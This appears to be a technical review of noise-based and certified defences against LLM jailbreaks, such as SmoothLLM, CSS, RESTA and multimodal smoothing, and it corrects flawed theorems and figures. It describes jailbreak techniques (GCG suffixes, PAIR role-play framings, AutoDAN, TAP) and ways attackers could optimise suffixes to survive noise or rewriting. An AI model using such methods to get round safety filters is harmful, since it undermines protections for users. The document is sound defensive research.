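On Vicuna, adding random rewriting to the noise roughly halves the attack success rate, and the learned rewriting policy removes the rest. But learned rewriting without noise comes within about two percentage points of the full defence on all three models, so noise adds little once the policy is used.

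### The refusal rate behind the guarantee

The word "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about voting. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model refuses a single copy of the attacked prompt after noise and repair, and let $m$ be the number of refusals among $n$ independent copies. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to fall below its expected value:

$$P\left(\frac{m}{n} \le \alpha - t\right) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

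The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies lead to refusals. Setting $t = \alpha - 1/2$ shows that it fails with a probability of at most $e^{-2n(\alpha - 1/2)^2}$. To keep this below a chosen level $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

With ten copies and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the square root is 0.387, so the model must already refuse about 89% of single copies.

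The bound is loose and the condition is stricter than necessary, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and the condition required. The number of refusals follows a binomial distribution, so the vote's failure rate can be calculated exactly, as Robey and colleagues did for SmoothLLM. With ten copies, a refusal rate of 70% is enough, and at 89% the vote would fail about 0.03% of the time, not 5%.

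A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes $\alpha$, the refusal rate after the attack, as given, even though the attacker is trying to reduce it. In a certificate like Levine and Feizi's, the defender measures $p_A$ on the prompt before the attack, and the proof limits how far any attack within the radius can lower the vote. This theorem shows that voting amplifies a high refusal rate but doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower that rate, so it is a conditional guarantee in the terms used for SmoothLLM.

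Lin and colleagues connect $\alpha$ to the noise rate $q$ through what they call a Lipschitz constant $L$:

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$$

The inequality above assumes that refusals rise at least in proportion to the noise. A Lipschitz condition normally only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it would allow $\alpha$ to rise by at most $Lq$, stay the same or fall. With $\alpha(0) = 0$, reaching 89% at 10% noise would take an $L$ of about 8.9, so each extra percentage point of noise would add almost nine points of refusals. That may be realistic for an ordinary GCG suffix. For a suffix that an attacker has optimised to survive noise, $L$ could be close to zero, and then no amount of noise would satisfy the condition. The inequality also cannot hold at every noise rate, since $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1.

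They use the same framework to argue that repair helps because rewriting changes more of the prompt, so the defence needs less noise to reach the number of changes that breaks the attack. They count every change made by the rewriting as further damage to the suffix. If the rewriting restores something the noise had broken, the defence needs more noise instead.

These defences all assume that jailbreak prompts are fragile. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), which describes a detector that adds noise inside the model, states that a successful jailbreak prompt is "inherently fragile" and that suitable noise will make it fail. Its experiments include GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo on several models, which is broader evidence than a test on GCG alone.

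### When repair restores the attack

A denoiser estimates what the sender meant, usually without information about which parts of the prompt came from an attacker. If a masked copy hides every adversarial token, the denoiser has no visible part of the attack from which to restore the rest, but such copies are extremely rare at the noise levels used against jailbreaks. With 30% of the tokens masked, an average copy still shows 14 tokens of a 20-token suffix, and the denoiser may well reconstruct the other six.

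Ji and colleagues found that rewriting often turns a GCG suffix into a readable instruction. In one example, a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity ends in a jumble that includes "mathematics" and a fragment of "laughed". Vicuna paraphrased this as a request for the same instructions "using mathematical concepts as a humorous approach". The model's answer to the original prompt had also included a promise of mathematical equations and humour, so the suffix evidently already carried some of that meaning.

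They then sorted 100 paraphrased GCG prompts by hand. In 17 the suffix had disappeared. The other 83 contained a recognisable strategy, such as a demand for a particular output format (25 prompts), a request to answer in code (23) or a change of tone (17). To check that these strategies came from the suffixes and not from the paraphrasing model, they showed people one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrased prompts, which made the same harmful request but came from different suffixes. People picked the prompt behind the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

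Restoring a suffix's meaning does not necessarily make it effective again. In the same experiments, GCG succeeded on only 12% of requests to Vicuna when the defence paraphrased every copy, compared with 100% without a defence, so most of the readable versions must have failed. GCG's search selects an exact string of tokens for its effect on the model, and a paraphrase loses that string even if it keeps the joke about mathematics. Safety training has probably also prepared models better for a harmful request in plain English than for one followed by symbols.

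Repair could help persuasive prompts more, since their effect depends mainly on their meaning. Ji and colleagues discuss a PAIR prompt about a character who must commit mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. They expected a summary to remove the fictional setting. The summary they print drops the detail about legal crime but keeps the character, the story and the instruction to begin with "Sure, here is an explanation". A rewritten prompt in Lin and colleagues' paper also keeps its story, about a security expert whose employer has found a flaw in its devices. Vicuna refused the rewritten prompt, but it had already refused the noisy version, so the example is not evidence that the repair caused the refusal.

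An attacker who knows about the repair step could look for suffixes whose most likely reconstruction is persuasive. Neither team ran GCG against a defended model, because the rewriting step gives the attacker no gradients. The lack of gradients is weak protection, since Chen and colleagues' attack on a filtered Llama 3 worked better with trial swaps alone than with gradients.

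## Training a model to judge prompts with missing tokens, 2026

A defender can train the model to judge damaged copies of a prompt directly instead of repairing them first. Levine and Feizi trained their image classifiers this way, and Zeng and colleagues did the same for text with RoBERTa. Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS), a defence from February 2026, applies the idea to a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CSS first fine-tunes the model on prompts with masked tokens, a step called Noise-Augmented Alignment Tuning (NAAT). It then masks some of the user's tokens at random in many copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse.

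Training a model to judge prompts with missing tokens is a good idea, and experiments in another field suggest it can help a lot. But the theorem behind the certificate is false, and the correct version certifies no edits at the setting the developers recommend.

### Masking through attention

A chat system adds fixed tokens to the user's message to mark who is speaking and where the answer begins. CSS always keeps these template tokens, on the assumption that an attacker cannot change them. It keeps $k$ of the $N$ tokens in the user's text, chosen uniformly at random, and masks the rest.

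A language model moves information between positions through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over the positions before it. CSS masks a token by setting its weight to zero, so it needs no mask symbol, and the rest of the computation cannot depend on what the token was. If two prompts agree on all visible tokens, the model must treat their masked copies identically, as the ablation proof requires. The chance that a copy hides all $r$ edited tokens is the same $\rho$ as for ablated images, with $N$ counting only the user's tokens.

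The certificate concerns whether the model refuses. In the experiments, a fine-tuned version of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 sorted responses into refusals and compliant answers. Chen and colleagues expect that it will be hard to obtain useful certificates of a model's output using such a judge.

### The training and its reported results

Training on masked prompts with safety labels means minimising the average penalty for a wrong judgement over random masks. For a prompt $x$ with correct label $y$ and a random mask $M$, the standard loss is

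$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, M)\big]$$

where $p(y \mid x, M)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label when it sees only the tokens that $M$ leaves visible.

A low loss implies a large vote. With two labels, a copy can vote wrongly only if the correct label has a probability of at most one half, which costs at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the average loss over the masked copies of one prompt is $\ell$, the share of wrong copies is therefore at most $\ell/\ln 2$, and

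$$p_A \ge 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

An average loss of 0.069 is enough for a vote of 90%. The defender still has to estimate $p_A$ for a new prompt by sampling, because the loss on training prompts does not determine it.

The CSS developers trained on 80% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests and kept the rest for testing. They call this an out-of-distribution test, but that label is too strong because both sets come from the same collection. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here of rank 64) and leaves the original model unchanged. Training ran for three passes over the data in batches of 128, with a learning rate that rose over the first 100 steps to a peak of 0.0002. Three passes over 416 requests would fill only about ten batches, too few for a 100-step warm-up, so the training set must have included many masked copies of each request, other prompts, or both. It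 would also need harmless prompts, since a model trained only on AdvBench could reach a loss of zero by refusing everything.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 84.2% of requests, and AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts, on 72.1%. TAP, in which a language model repeatedly branches and refines attack prompts, succeeded on 68.9%. When CSS kept 70% of the user's tokens, the rates fell to 1.2% for GCG, 1.5% for AutoDAN and 0.8% for TAP. Reported accuracy on ordinary questions dropped only from 96.5% to 94.1%, and the reported mean certified radius in the GCG test was 14.6 tokens.

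The attack results do not depend on the theorem and may well be right. But at this setting, almost no masked copy omits an entire 20-token suffix, so the low success rates must come from suffixes failing when some of their tokens are missing, and from the extra refusal training. An attacker who optimises a suffix against masked copies of the fine-tuned model might succeed more often.

### The margin in the theorem

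Let $p_B$ be the share of copies on which the model complies. By Levine and Feizi's argument, editing $r$ tokens can at worst lower the refusal share by $1-\rho$ and raise the compliance share by the same amount. Refusal still wins if

$$p_A - p_B > 2 - 2\rho$$

The CSS proof derives this rule correctly. It then ends by stating that this inequality gives the theorem, but the condition printed in the theorem is

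$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$$

The certification algorithm uses the printed version. An approximation for sparse masks later in the same paper uses the correct one.

The printed rule requires a margin $p_A - p_B$ exactly 1 lower than the proof does, which is a large difference because the margin can never exceed 1. For a single edit at 70% retention, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the printed rule requires a margin of only 0.4. The correct rule requires a margin above 1.4, which is impossible, so the proof certifies no edits for any prompt.

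An example shows that the printed rule is false. Suppose the model refuses every masked copy of a harmful request, but complies whenever it sees one particular trigger word. Before the attack the margin is 1, so the printed rule certifies the request against several edits. The attacker then replaces one token with the trigger, which is visible in 70% of the copies, so the vote becomes 70% to 30% in favour of complying. The CSS paper uses a model with such a trigger to argue that nobody could prove a better bound. The example does show that for the correct rule, but it also disproves the theorem as printed.

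With two labels, $p_B = 1-p_A$, so the correct rule becomes $p_A - (1-\rho) > 1/2$ and the printed rule becomes $p_A - (1-\rho) > 0$. The left side of both rules is the smallest share of copies that can still lead to refusals after the attack. The printed rule therefore guarantees only that some copies still lead to refusals, and most may lead to compliance.

### Radii beyond either rule

The published radii are too large even for the printed rule. The developers sampled 100,000 copies and worked at 99.9% confidence, so a unanimous vote establishes that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993. The printed rule then requires $\rho$ to exceed 0.00007. At 70% retention, $\rho$ is at most $0.3^r$ for $r$ edits, which is 0.00022 for seven edits and 0.000066 for eight. No prompt can therefore have a certified radius above seven, so the mean cannot be 14.6. To certify 15 edits, the defender would need a unanimous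 vote of about 480 million copies. Because it relies on sampling, the certificate is also probabilistic, although the abstract calls it "deterministic".

The same calculation works for every retention rate the developers tested. The limits below assume a unanimous vote and a very long prompt, and shorter prompts can only have lower limits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

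| Tokens kept | Published median radius | Limit under the printed rule | Limit under the correct rule | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 42 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | 0 | 67.2% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 0 | 68.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

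All nine medians exceed what the correct rule allows, and those at 50%, 60% and 70% retention also exceed what the printed rule allows. The developers report that 12.8% of prompts were certified against five edits at 90% retention, where even the printed rule allows at most four.

A typical AdvBench request is also too short for a certified radius of 15. It has about 15 tokens, so with that radius an attacker could replace all of them without changing the decision, and the defence would have to refuse every 15-token prompt. The formula rules out this radius too, because at 70% retention each copy of the request hides only four or five tokens. With six edits, at least one edited token is always visible and $\rho$ is zero.

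The developers may have computed the radii on longer prompts that already contained an attack. The mean radius in their results table differs by attack (14.6 for GCG, 15.2 for TAP and 14.3 for AutoDAN), but a certificate for the original request is computed before any attack, so it cannot depend on which one follows. A radius measured around an attacked prompt would only indicate how many further edits the refusal could withstand.

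### Figures that disagree

Other numbers in the CSS paper conflict. Benign accuracy, defined as accuracy on MMLU, is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, both at 70% retention. The lower figure fits the rest of its table, where accuracy levels off at about 68% as more tokens become visible. If the 94.1% is correct, it must measure something else. As retention falls from 70% to 30%, response times rise from 1.95 to 2.15 seconds in one table but fall from 98 to 61 milliseconds in another.

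The comparison with SmoothLLM has similar errors. The results table gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 62.1%, a mean radius of 4.2 and a response time of 2.10 seconds, but the text reports 4.2% as the certified accuracy and 2.10 tokens as the mean radius. A breakdown by type of harm gives certified accuracies of 72.1% for one edit, 37.8% for three and 9.2% for five, but the text attributes the 37.8% to one edit. SmoothLLM's own formula does not produce a radius for a particular prompt.

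SmoothLLM's reported benign accuracy of 74.3% is probably lower than it would be at its usual noise levels. The comparison matched its noise level to the retention rates of CSS. If 70% retention was matched by changing 30% of the characters, only about one five-letter word in six would stay intact. That is more noise than most of the SmoothLLM experiments used.

### Evidence that training on noise raises the vote

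Training on noise can still help even though the theorem is faulty, because a higher $p_A$ can enlarge the certified radius under any valid smoothing proof. The cleanest test is to compare the same model with and without this training.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, made this comparison on a different task. Llama 3 and Qwen3, each with eight billion parameters, read a written summary of a network connection, with details such as packet counts and port numbers, and classified it as normal or as one of several types of attack. The defence added Gaussian noise to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, and used Cohen and colleagues' radius formula. Li trained the models on one clean copy and two noisy copies of each training record.

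| Dataset | Model | Certified accuracy, clean training | Certified accuracy, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Llama 3 | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Llama 3 | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 56.7% | 100% |

These figures are for a radius of 0.05, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 on features scaled to a common range. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on CIC-IDS-2018, which has four classes, and 33% on HIKARI-2021, which has three. A model trained on clean CIC-IDS-2018 records had classified about 84% of unaltered records correctly, so the low certified accuracy came from the noise. After training with noise, the smoothed Llama 3 classified 82% of the records correctly. The median radius was 0.456 for three of the four combinations in the table, which is the largest radius that 200 noisy copies can certify and requires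 all of them to receive the same label. The vote was therefore unanimous for a typical certified record in those three combinations.

On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, increasing the number of noisy training copies per record from two to four raised certified accuracy from 4% to 76% for Llama 3 and from 10% to 69% for Qwen3. The share of records on which Llama 3 had no clear majority fell from 78% to 12.5%. On CIC-IDS-2018, however, the same change lowered Llama 3's certified accuracy from 76% to 61%. Each result comes from a single training run and at most 168 test records, so some of this variation could be chance, but the improvement on RT-IoT2022 is far too large for that.

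The training noise also has to match the noise used for certification. When Li added noise to all features, the certified accuracy of the Llama 3 model trained on noise in the attacker's features fell from 76% to 4% on CIC-IDS-2018. A model trained on noise in all features reached 57% in the same test. For masked prompts, this suggests fine-tuning at the retention rate that the certificate will use, as Levine and Feizi did for images. The CSS developers searched for the best rate between 30% and 70%, but these rates are too high to certify two edits by majority vote. Good results from a model trained at 70% would be weak evidence of its accuracy at 20%.

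Masking is also harsher than Gaussian noise, because it removes most of a prompt's words, whereas the noise only slightly blurs the features of a network record. The text classifiers in *CERT-ED*, which are RoBERTa models fine-tuned on texts with a random 90% of the words deleted, give a better idea of what training can achieve when most words are missing. The film reviews and emails in the tests both averaged about 230 words. The spam classifier was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an unprotected model, and had a median certified radius of six words, the maximum possible at that deletion rate. The model that judged whether a review was positive was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for an unprotected model, and had a median radius of two words.

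Since length, deletion rate and type of model were nearly the same, the difference probably comes from how many words indicate the label, as it did for RanMASK on news items and film-review sentences. Harmful requests vary in the same way. In the CSS results, 88.1% of self-harm prompts were certified against five edits, compared with 65.1% of chemical synthesis prompts. The developers suggest that hiding technical keywords makes the intent harder to recognise. These certificates are invalid, but the published rule still gives larger radii to prompts with more consistent votes, so the ranking of categories may be informative.

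### Settings that would give a valid certificate

With a majority vote, CSS would have to hide more than half of the user's tokens to certify even one edit. At 40% retention, the model would have to refuse more than 90% of the masked copies to certify one edit. The developers report MMLU accuracy of 62.4% at that rate, about six points lower than with nearly all tokens visible. At 20% retention, where CSS could in principle certify three edits, accuracy is 48.6%.

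A defender could avoid this loss by using the masked copies only to decide whether to block a prompt, and having an ordinary model answer the full text of prompts that pass. The certificate would then cover the blocking decision. Answers to the prompts that pass would be as good as before, but the defence would wrongly block some prompts and need extra computation for the vote.

Alternatively, the defender could keep 70% of the tokens and block a prompt when far fewer than half of the copies look harmful. Let the threshold $\tau$ be the share of copies that must look harmful before the system blocks the prompt. Chen and colleagues leave its value to the defender, and the certificate holds if

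$$p_A - (1-\rho) \ge \tau$$

Even if the model flags every masked copy, the threshold can then be at most 0.3 to certify against one edit, 0.09 for two and 0.027 for three. If it flags 95% of the copies, the limits fall to 0.25 for one edit and 0.04 for two, and no threshold above zero certifies against three. Training matters more here than with a majority vote, because lowering $p_A$ from 1 to 0.95 more than halves the limit for two edits.

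The printed theorem corresponds to a threshold of zero, which no real system could use. At 70% retention and seven edits, the theorem guarantees only that about one copy in 6,700 still leads to a refusal. To have a 95% chance of seeing one refusal, the defender would have to run about 20,000 copies of every prompt. The system would also have to block any harmless prompt for which a single copy in thousands led to a refusal.

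Short requests are a problem in both settings. Suppose a detector certifies "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" as harmful against one edit. If "cake" takes up as many tokens as "bomb", the same certificate covers "Write a tutorial on how to make a cake", so the detector must flag that too. The two prompts produce identical copies whenever the last word is hidden. To reach a high $p_A$ on the first prompt, a model must learn to classify those copies as harmful, and it will then do the same when they come from the second. Fine-tuning on masked prompts can have this effect if the training data contain many harmful requests of that form and few harmless ones. The certified radius would then increase partly because the detector had become worse at telling such requests apart. A fair test needs harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, because questions unlike harmful requests,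 such as those in MMLU, would hardly reveal this problem.

### Suffixes make the prompt longer

A corrected CSS certificate would still cover only replacements, not the tokens that GCG appends. At 70% retention, each copy of a 20-token request keeps 14 tokens. Adding a 20-token suffix raises that to 28, so no copy of the attacked prompt can match a copy of the original, and the proof depends on the two sets of copies overlapping.

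Deleting tokens and closing the gaps solves this. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, point out that deletion alone is enough to certify insertions as well as replacements, because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same remainder. Suppose the defence deletes each token independently with probability $\beta$ and the attacker adds $m$ tokens. With probability $\beta^m$ a copy loses all of them, and what remains is an ordinary random copy of the original request. The correct label therefore keeps at least

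$$\beta^m\, p_A$$

of the vote, as the general bound in *CERT-ED* also gives. With 90% deletion and $p_A = 0.9$, five added tokens leave at least 53% of the vote, while five replaced tokens would guarantee only 49%. Additions do slightly less damage because they leave the original tokens in place. But 20 added tokens reduce the guaranteed share to 11%, so a full GCG suffix still requires either a very low threshold or almost complete deletion.

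Huang and colleagues also adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text. Their basic rule deletes a share $1 - K/N$ of a text with $N$ tokens, so about $K$ tokens remain regardless of length. An attacker who adds tokens therefore raises the deletion rate, so the proof has to compare copies made at two different rates. The procedure checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the radius. Compared with fixed rates on four text-classification datasets, adapting the rate increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and reduced clean accuracy by at most two percentage points.

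The basic rule would delete too little from very short texts to certify anything, so Huang and colleagues set a minimum deletion rate, which they acknowledge may lower accuracy. On Yelp reviews, the clear gains came in the longest quarter of the texts, but a harmful request with a GCG suffix is usually only a few dozen tokens long.

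## Adding noise to embeddings and images, 2025 to 2026

A certificate based on the number of edited tokens treats all replacements as equally large, so changing "bomb" to "bombs" counts as much as changing it to "cake". Embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens, allow finer distinctions because tokens with similar uses tend to have vectors that are close together. A defender can also add Gaussian noise to an embedding, but not to a word, because the rest of the model accepts any vector of the right size, even one that matches no token. Adding this noise requires access to the model's internals, which SmoothLLM does not need.

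### RESTA

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, describe a defence called RESTA, which they first presented at a workshop in December 2024. RESTA makes ten copies of the user's message and adds separate noise to the embeddings of each. The model predicts the next token of the answer for each copy in parallel, and RESTA appends the most common prediction, without noise, to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the answer from the original, noise-free prompt. The idea is that an answer that opens with a refusal will usually continue as one.

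Hase and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise can move a vector in any direction, while "hard directional" noise moves it only along its own direction, which they hoped would preserve more of the meaning. The table shows results for hard directional noise on Vicuna-13B, using stored attack prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers, and IFEval measures how often the model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

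| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not listed | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not listed | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA did better than SmoothLLM on both safety and usefulness, although at σ = 1.0 it still lowered the model's IFEval score by two fifths. The GCG results matter least, because a perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt while rejecting under 1% of harmless ones. The filter did little against PAIR or a random-search attack. RESTA cut the random-search attack's success rate from 96% to 44%, but the 44% comes from a different kind of noise, chosen after the results were known, and a deployed system would have to settle on one kind in advance.

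RESTA offers no certificate, and its settings could hardly support one. Even if all ten copies agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.501, which gives a radius of about $0.003\sigma$ under Cohen and colleagues' formula. Hard directional noise rules out a certificate however many copies the defender uses. It keeps every noisy version of a token on one line through the origin, and the lines for two tokens normally meet only at the origin. A smoothing proof depends on overlap between the noisy copies of the original and edited prompts, but under this noise they almost never coincide.

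### What an embedding radius excludes

Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to enough copies of a prompt's embeddings would give a valid certified radius in embedding space. But a text attacker can only replace one token's vector with another's. If the radius is smaller than the shortest distance between two token vectors, it covers only the original prompt, so the certificate doesn't protect against any edit.

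Published radii can be too small to cover even one token swap. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify which token a component of a small language model attends to most when every coordinate of the embeddings may shift by up to 0.001 or 0.002. By their calibration, that is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings with a bound of 0.1 and found that, in all six tasks, the nearest token to every altered vector was still the original one.

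A defender can run a similar test on any certificate by listing the vocabulary tokens within the radius of each prompt token. If the list consists of plurals and misspellings, the certificate covers little beyond those edits. GCG is not limited to such edits, because it selects tokens for their effect on the model.

### Counting tokens and measuring distance together

Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing (DCRS), presented at ICML 2026, selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings (*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*). Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move.

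A simple bound for noise of this kind shows what the combination gains. Suppose the attacker changes $r$ tokens and moves each embedding by at most $D$. In a copy that shows $j$ of the changed tokens, the visible text has moved by at most $\sqrt{j}\,D$. The noise turns the original and the edited text into two bell curves of the same width, with centres at most that far apart. Whatever the base model does, its chance of giving the correct label can differ between the two by no more than the part of the curves that doesn't overlap, which is $2\Phi(\sqrt{j}\,D/2\sigma) - 1$. Averaging over the random subsets, with $P(j)$ as the chance that a copy shows $j$ edits, gives

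$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - \sum_{j=1}^{r} P(j)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{j}\,D}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

For very distant tokens the bracket is 1, and this becomes Levine and Feizi's rule. For nearby tokens the loss is smaller. With 70% of tokens visible and $p_A = 0.9$, masking alone guarantees only 20% of the vote after one edit. If the edit moves the embedding by no more than $\sigma$, the guarantee rises to 63%, so the label keeps its majority. At a distance of $3\sigma$ it is 29%. (A worst-case calculation like Cohen and colleagues' would give somewhat higher figures.)

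DCRS pads every prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so adding a suffix counts as replacing some of those tokens. If the fixed length is 100, a 15-token request has 85 dummy tokens, and a 20-token suffix replaces 20 of them. The proof doesn't cover prompts that exceed the fixed length. In practice, it also doesn't cover text inserted at the front, which shifts every later token.

Padding also determines the distance $D$, because each suffix token moves an embedding from the dummy's vector to that of a token the attacker chose. For a guarantee against arbitrary suffixes, $D$ must therefore be the distance from the dummy to the furthest token in the vocabulary. With a 20-token suffix, 20% of tokens visible and $\sigma = D$, the bound above implies that a base model that is right on every copy keeps at least 35% of the vote, compared with about 1% from masking alone. This is too small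 a share for a majority vote, but more than enough for a detector with a low threshold.

This requires strong noise. When $\sigma = D$, a token's noisy vector lies closer to a given wrong token than to the correct one 31% of the time if the two tokens are $D$ apart, and more often if they are closer. The model would have to recognise a harmful request from a fifth of its tokens, each with this much noise added. *Text-CRS* (2023), an earlier defence, added Gaussian noise to embeddings to certify robustness to word insertions. Strong noise distorted the embedding space so much that training barely converged. Adding a network to reconstruct the clean embeddings raised average accuracy by 10% for a small model that represented each word with 300 numbers.

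### Vision-language models

Pixels vary almost continuously, so a certified radius around an image does exclude real attacks. Vision-language models read an image and a text prompt, and an attacker can alter the image until the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Seferis and colleagues defend against this by adding Gaussian noise to the image, but not to the text, and voting over the model's answers.

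Besides having a judge model label each answer harmful or harmless, they suggest two other ways to sort answers into classes for a vote. A robot's model may already choose from a fixed list of actions, such as closing a gripper, and each action can serve as a class. For open-ended answers, the judge compares each new answer with earlier ones and adds a vote to one that means the same.

The judge makes mistakes, so the share $q$ of answers it labels harmless may differ from the true share $p$. If it errs at the same rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions, then

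$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

Errors of this kind pull $q$ towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that if $q$ is above one half, a defender can use it as a lower bound for $p$ without knowing $\varepsilon$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. This fails when the judge makes mostly one kind of error. Suppose 55% of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses a fifth of those but never labels a harmless one harmful. It then labels 56% of all answers harmless, so the majority vote is "harmless" even though most answers are harmful. It is safer to treat the model and the judge together as the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then certifies the judge's verdict without any assumption about the judge's errors, though the verdict may be wrong.

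Generating thousands of answers per prompt is slow, so the method's practical value depends on how few will do. Seferis and colleagues estimate the share of the ideal radius that $n$ samples retain as

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 3.29 at 99.9% confidence. This assumes that most inputs have a $p_A$ of at least 0.7. The formula gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In tests on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, 100 samples gave about half the radius of 10,000, as predicted, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four A100 processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38, while an ordinary answer took about 1.6.

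The abstract describes reducing the number of samples by two to three orders of magnitude "with minimal loss". Relative to the 100,000 samples Cohen and colleagues used, that description fits a cut to 1,000, which loses about 16% of the radius by the formula, but not a cut to 100, which loses more than half.

The certificate covers small changes to one particular image, but not changes to the text. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually supplies the image and can choose any starting image, so certifying a refusal around one image gives little assurance about others. In one published example, the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images, so there was no refusal to certify.

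### Changing text and image together

A detector may need both text and image to recognise harm, as with a hateful meme whose picture and caption are each harmless alone. Delattre and colleagues collected 400 such memes, which the detector LLaVA-Guard labelled unsafe only when given both. An attacker can alter both, and separate certificates for text and image do not guarantee protection against this. If the detector flags 90% of noisy copies, and altering either input alone could reduce that to 60%, each certificate holds under a majority vote. Altering both might reduce it to 30%, and the majority vote would then miss the harm.

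Their proof looks for the worst detector over text and image jointly. For each noisy pair, let $\gamma_1$ be how much likelier its text is after the attack than before, and $\gamma_2$ the same for its image. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the pair as a whole becomes $\gamma_1\gamma_2$ times likelier. The worst detector flags only the pairs for which this product is at most some cut-off $t$. The certificate finds $t$ from the vote before the attack and uses it to compute the vote afterwards:

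$$P_{\text{before}}(\gamma_1\gamma_2 \le t) = p_A, \qquad p_{\text{adv}} = P_{\text{after}}(\gamma_1\gamma_2 \le t)$$

Text noise alone gives $\gamma_1$ only a few possible values, so there may be no cut-off $t$ that matches $p_A$ exactly. Adding Gaussian noise to the image smooths out the jumps between these values, so exactly one $t$ matches.

The joint method certified suffixes averaging 3.07 tokens, and an average image radius of 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. Text-only smoothing certified 3.26 tokens, and image-only smoothing certified a radius of 3.99. These averages cover only the 100 memes for which at least one method certified something. The joint method certified an average of only 0.33 tokens against attacks that replace tokens. An image change of length 3.76, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, shifts each colour value by about 2.5 of 255 brightness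 levels.

Much of the image radius comes from the threshold, which Delattre and colleagues set at $\tau = 0.000046$. With no change to the text, the radius is

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$$

and the second term alone contributes $3.9\sigma$. A meme that the detector flags in only half of its noisy copies would have a radius of zero under majority voting, but $3.9\sigma$ here.

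The suffix results also assume that the defender knows where the original prompt ends, because the defence adds text noise only after that point. This is realistic when a system appends an outside document to a trusted instruction, but not when one user wrote both the request and the suffix. The assumption greatly affects accuracy. With a quarter of the tokens replaced at random and no image noise, the smoothed detector was right on 95% of examples when the noise covered only the suffix, and on 32% when it covered the whole text.

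Delattre and colleagues replace suffix tokens with random ones because, they argue, masking would require $p_A \ge 1-\beta^d$ for a suffix of $d$ tokens. This requirement holds if the mask differs from the padding, but their appendix uses the padding token as the mask. Masking then leaves an unattacked prompt's padding unchanged and removes a whole suffix with probability $\beta^d$, so at least $\beta^d p_A$ of the vote remains. At their setting of $\beta = 0.25$, masking certifies seven tokens whenever $p_A$ is above 76%, while random replacement can certify at most five, even if all 10,000 sampled copies are flagged.

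They also attacked the smoothed detector directly, optimising suffix and image together. For attacks within the certified limits, their results table gives a "Safe" figure of 74%. They define this in the text as the fraction of trials that crossed the decision threshold, which would mean the attack broke most of the certificates. In their discussion, however, they treat it as the average share of noisy copies labelled safe, which is consistent with the theorem. On that reading, a majority vote would have labelled a typical attacked meme safe, but the certificate held because the threshold requires only about one flagged copy in 22,000. For an input right at that threshold, a system would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy.

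## Attacks that know the defence and jailbreaks without a suffix

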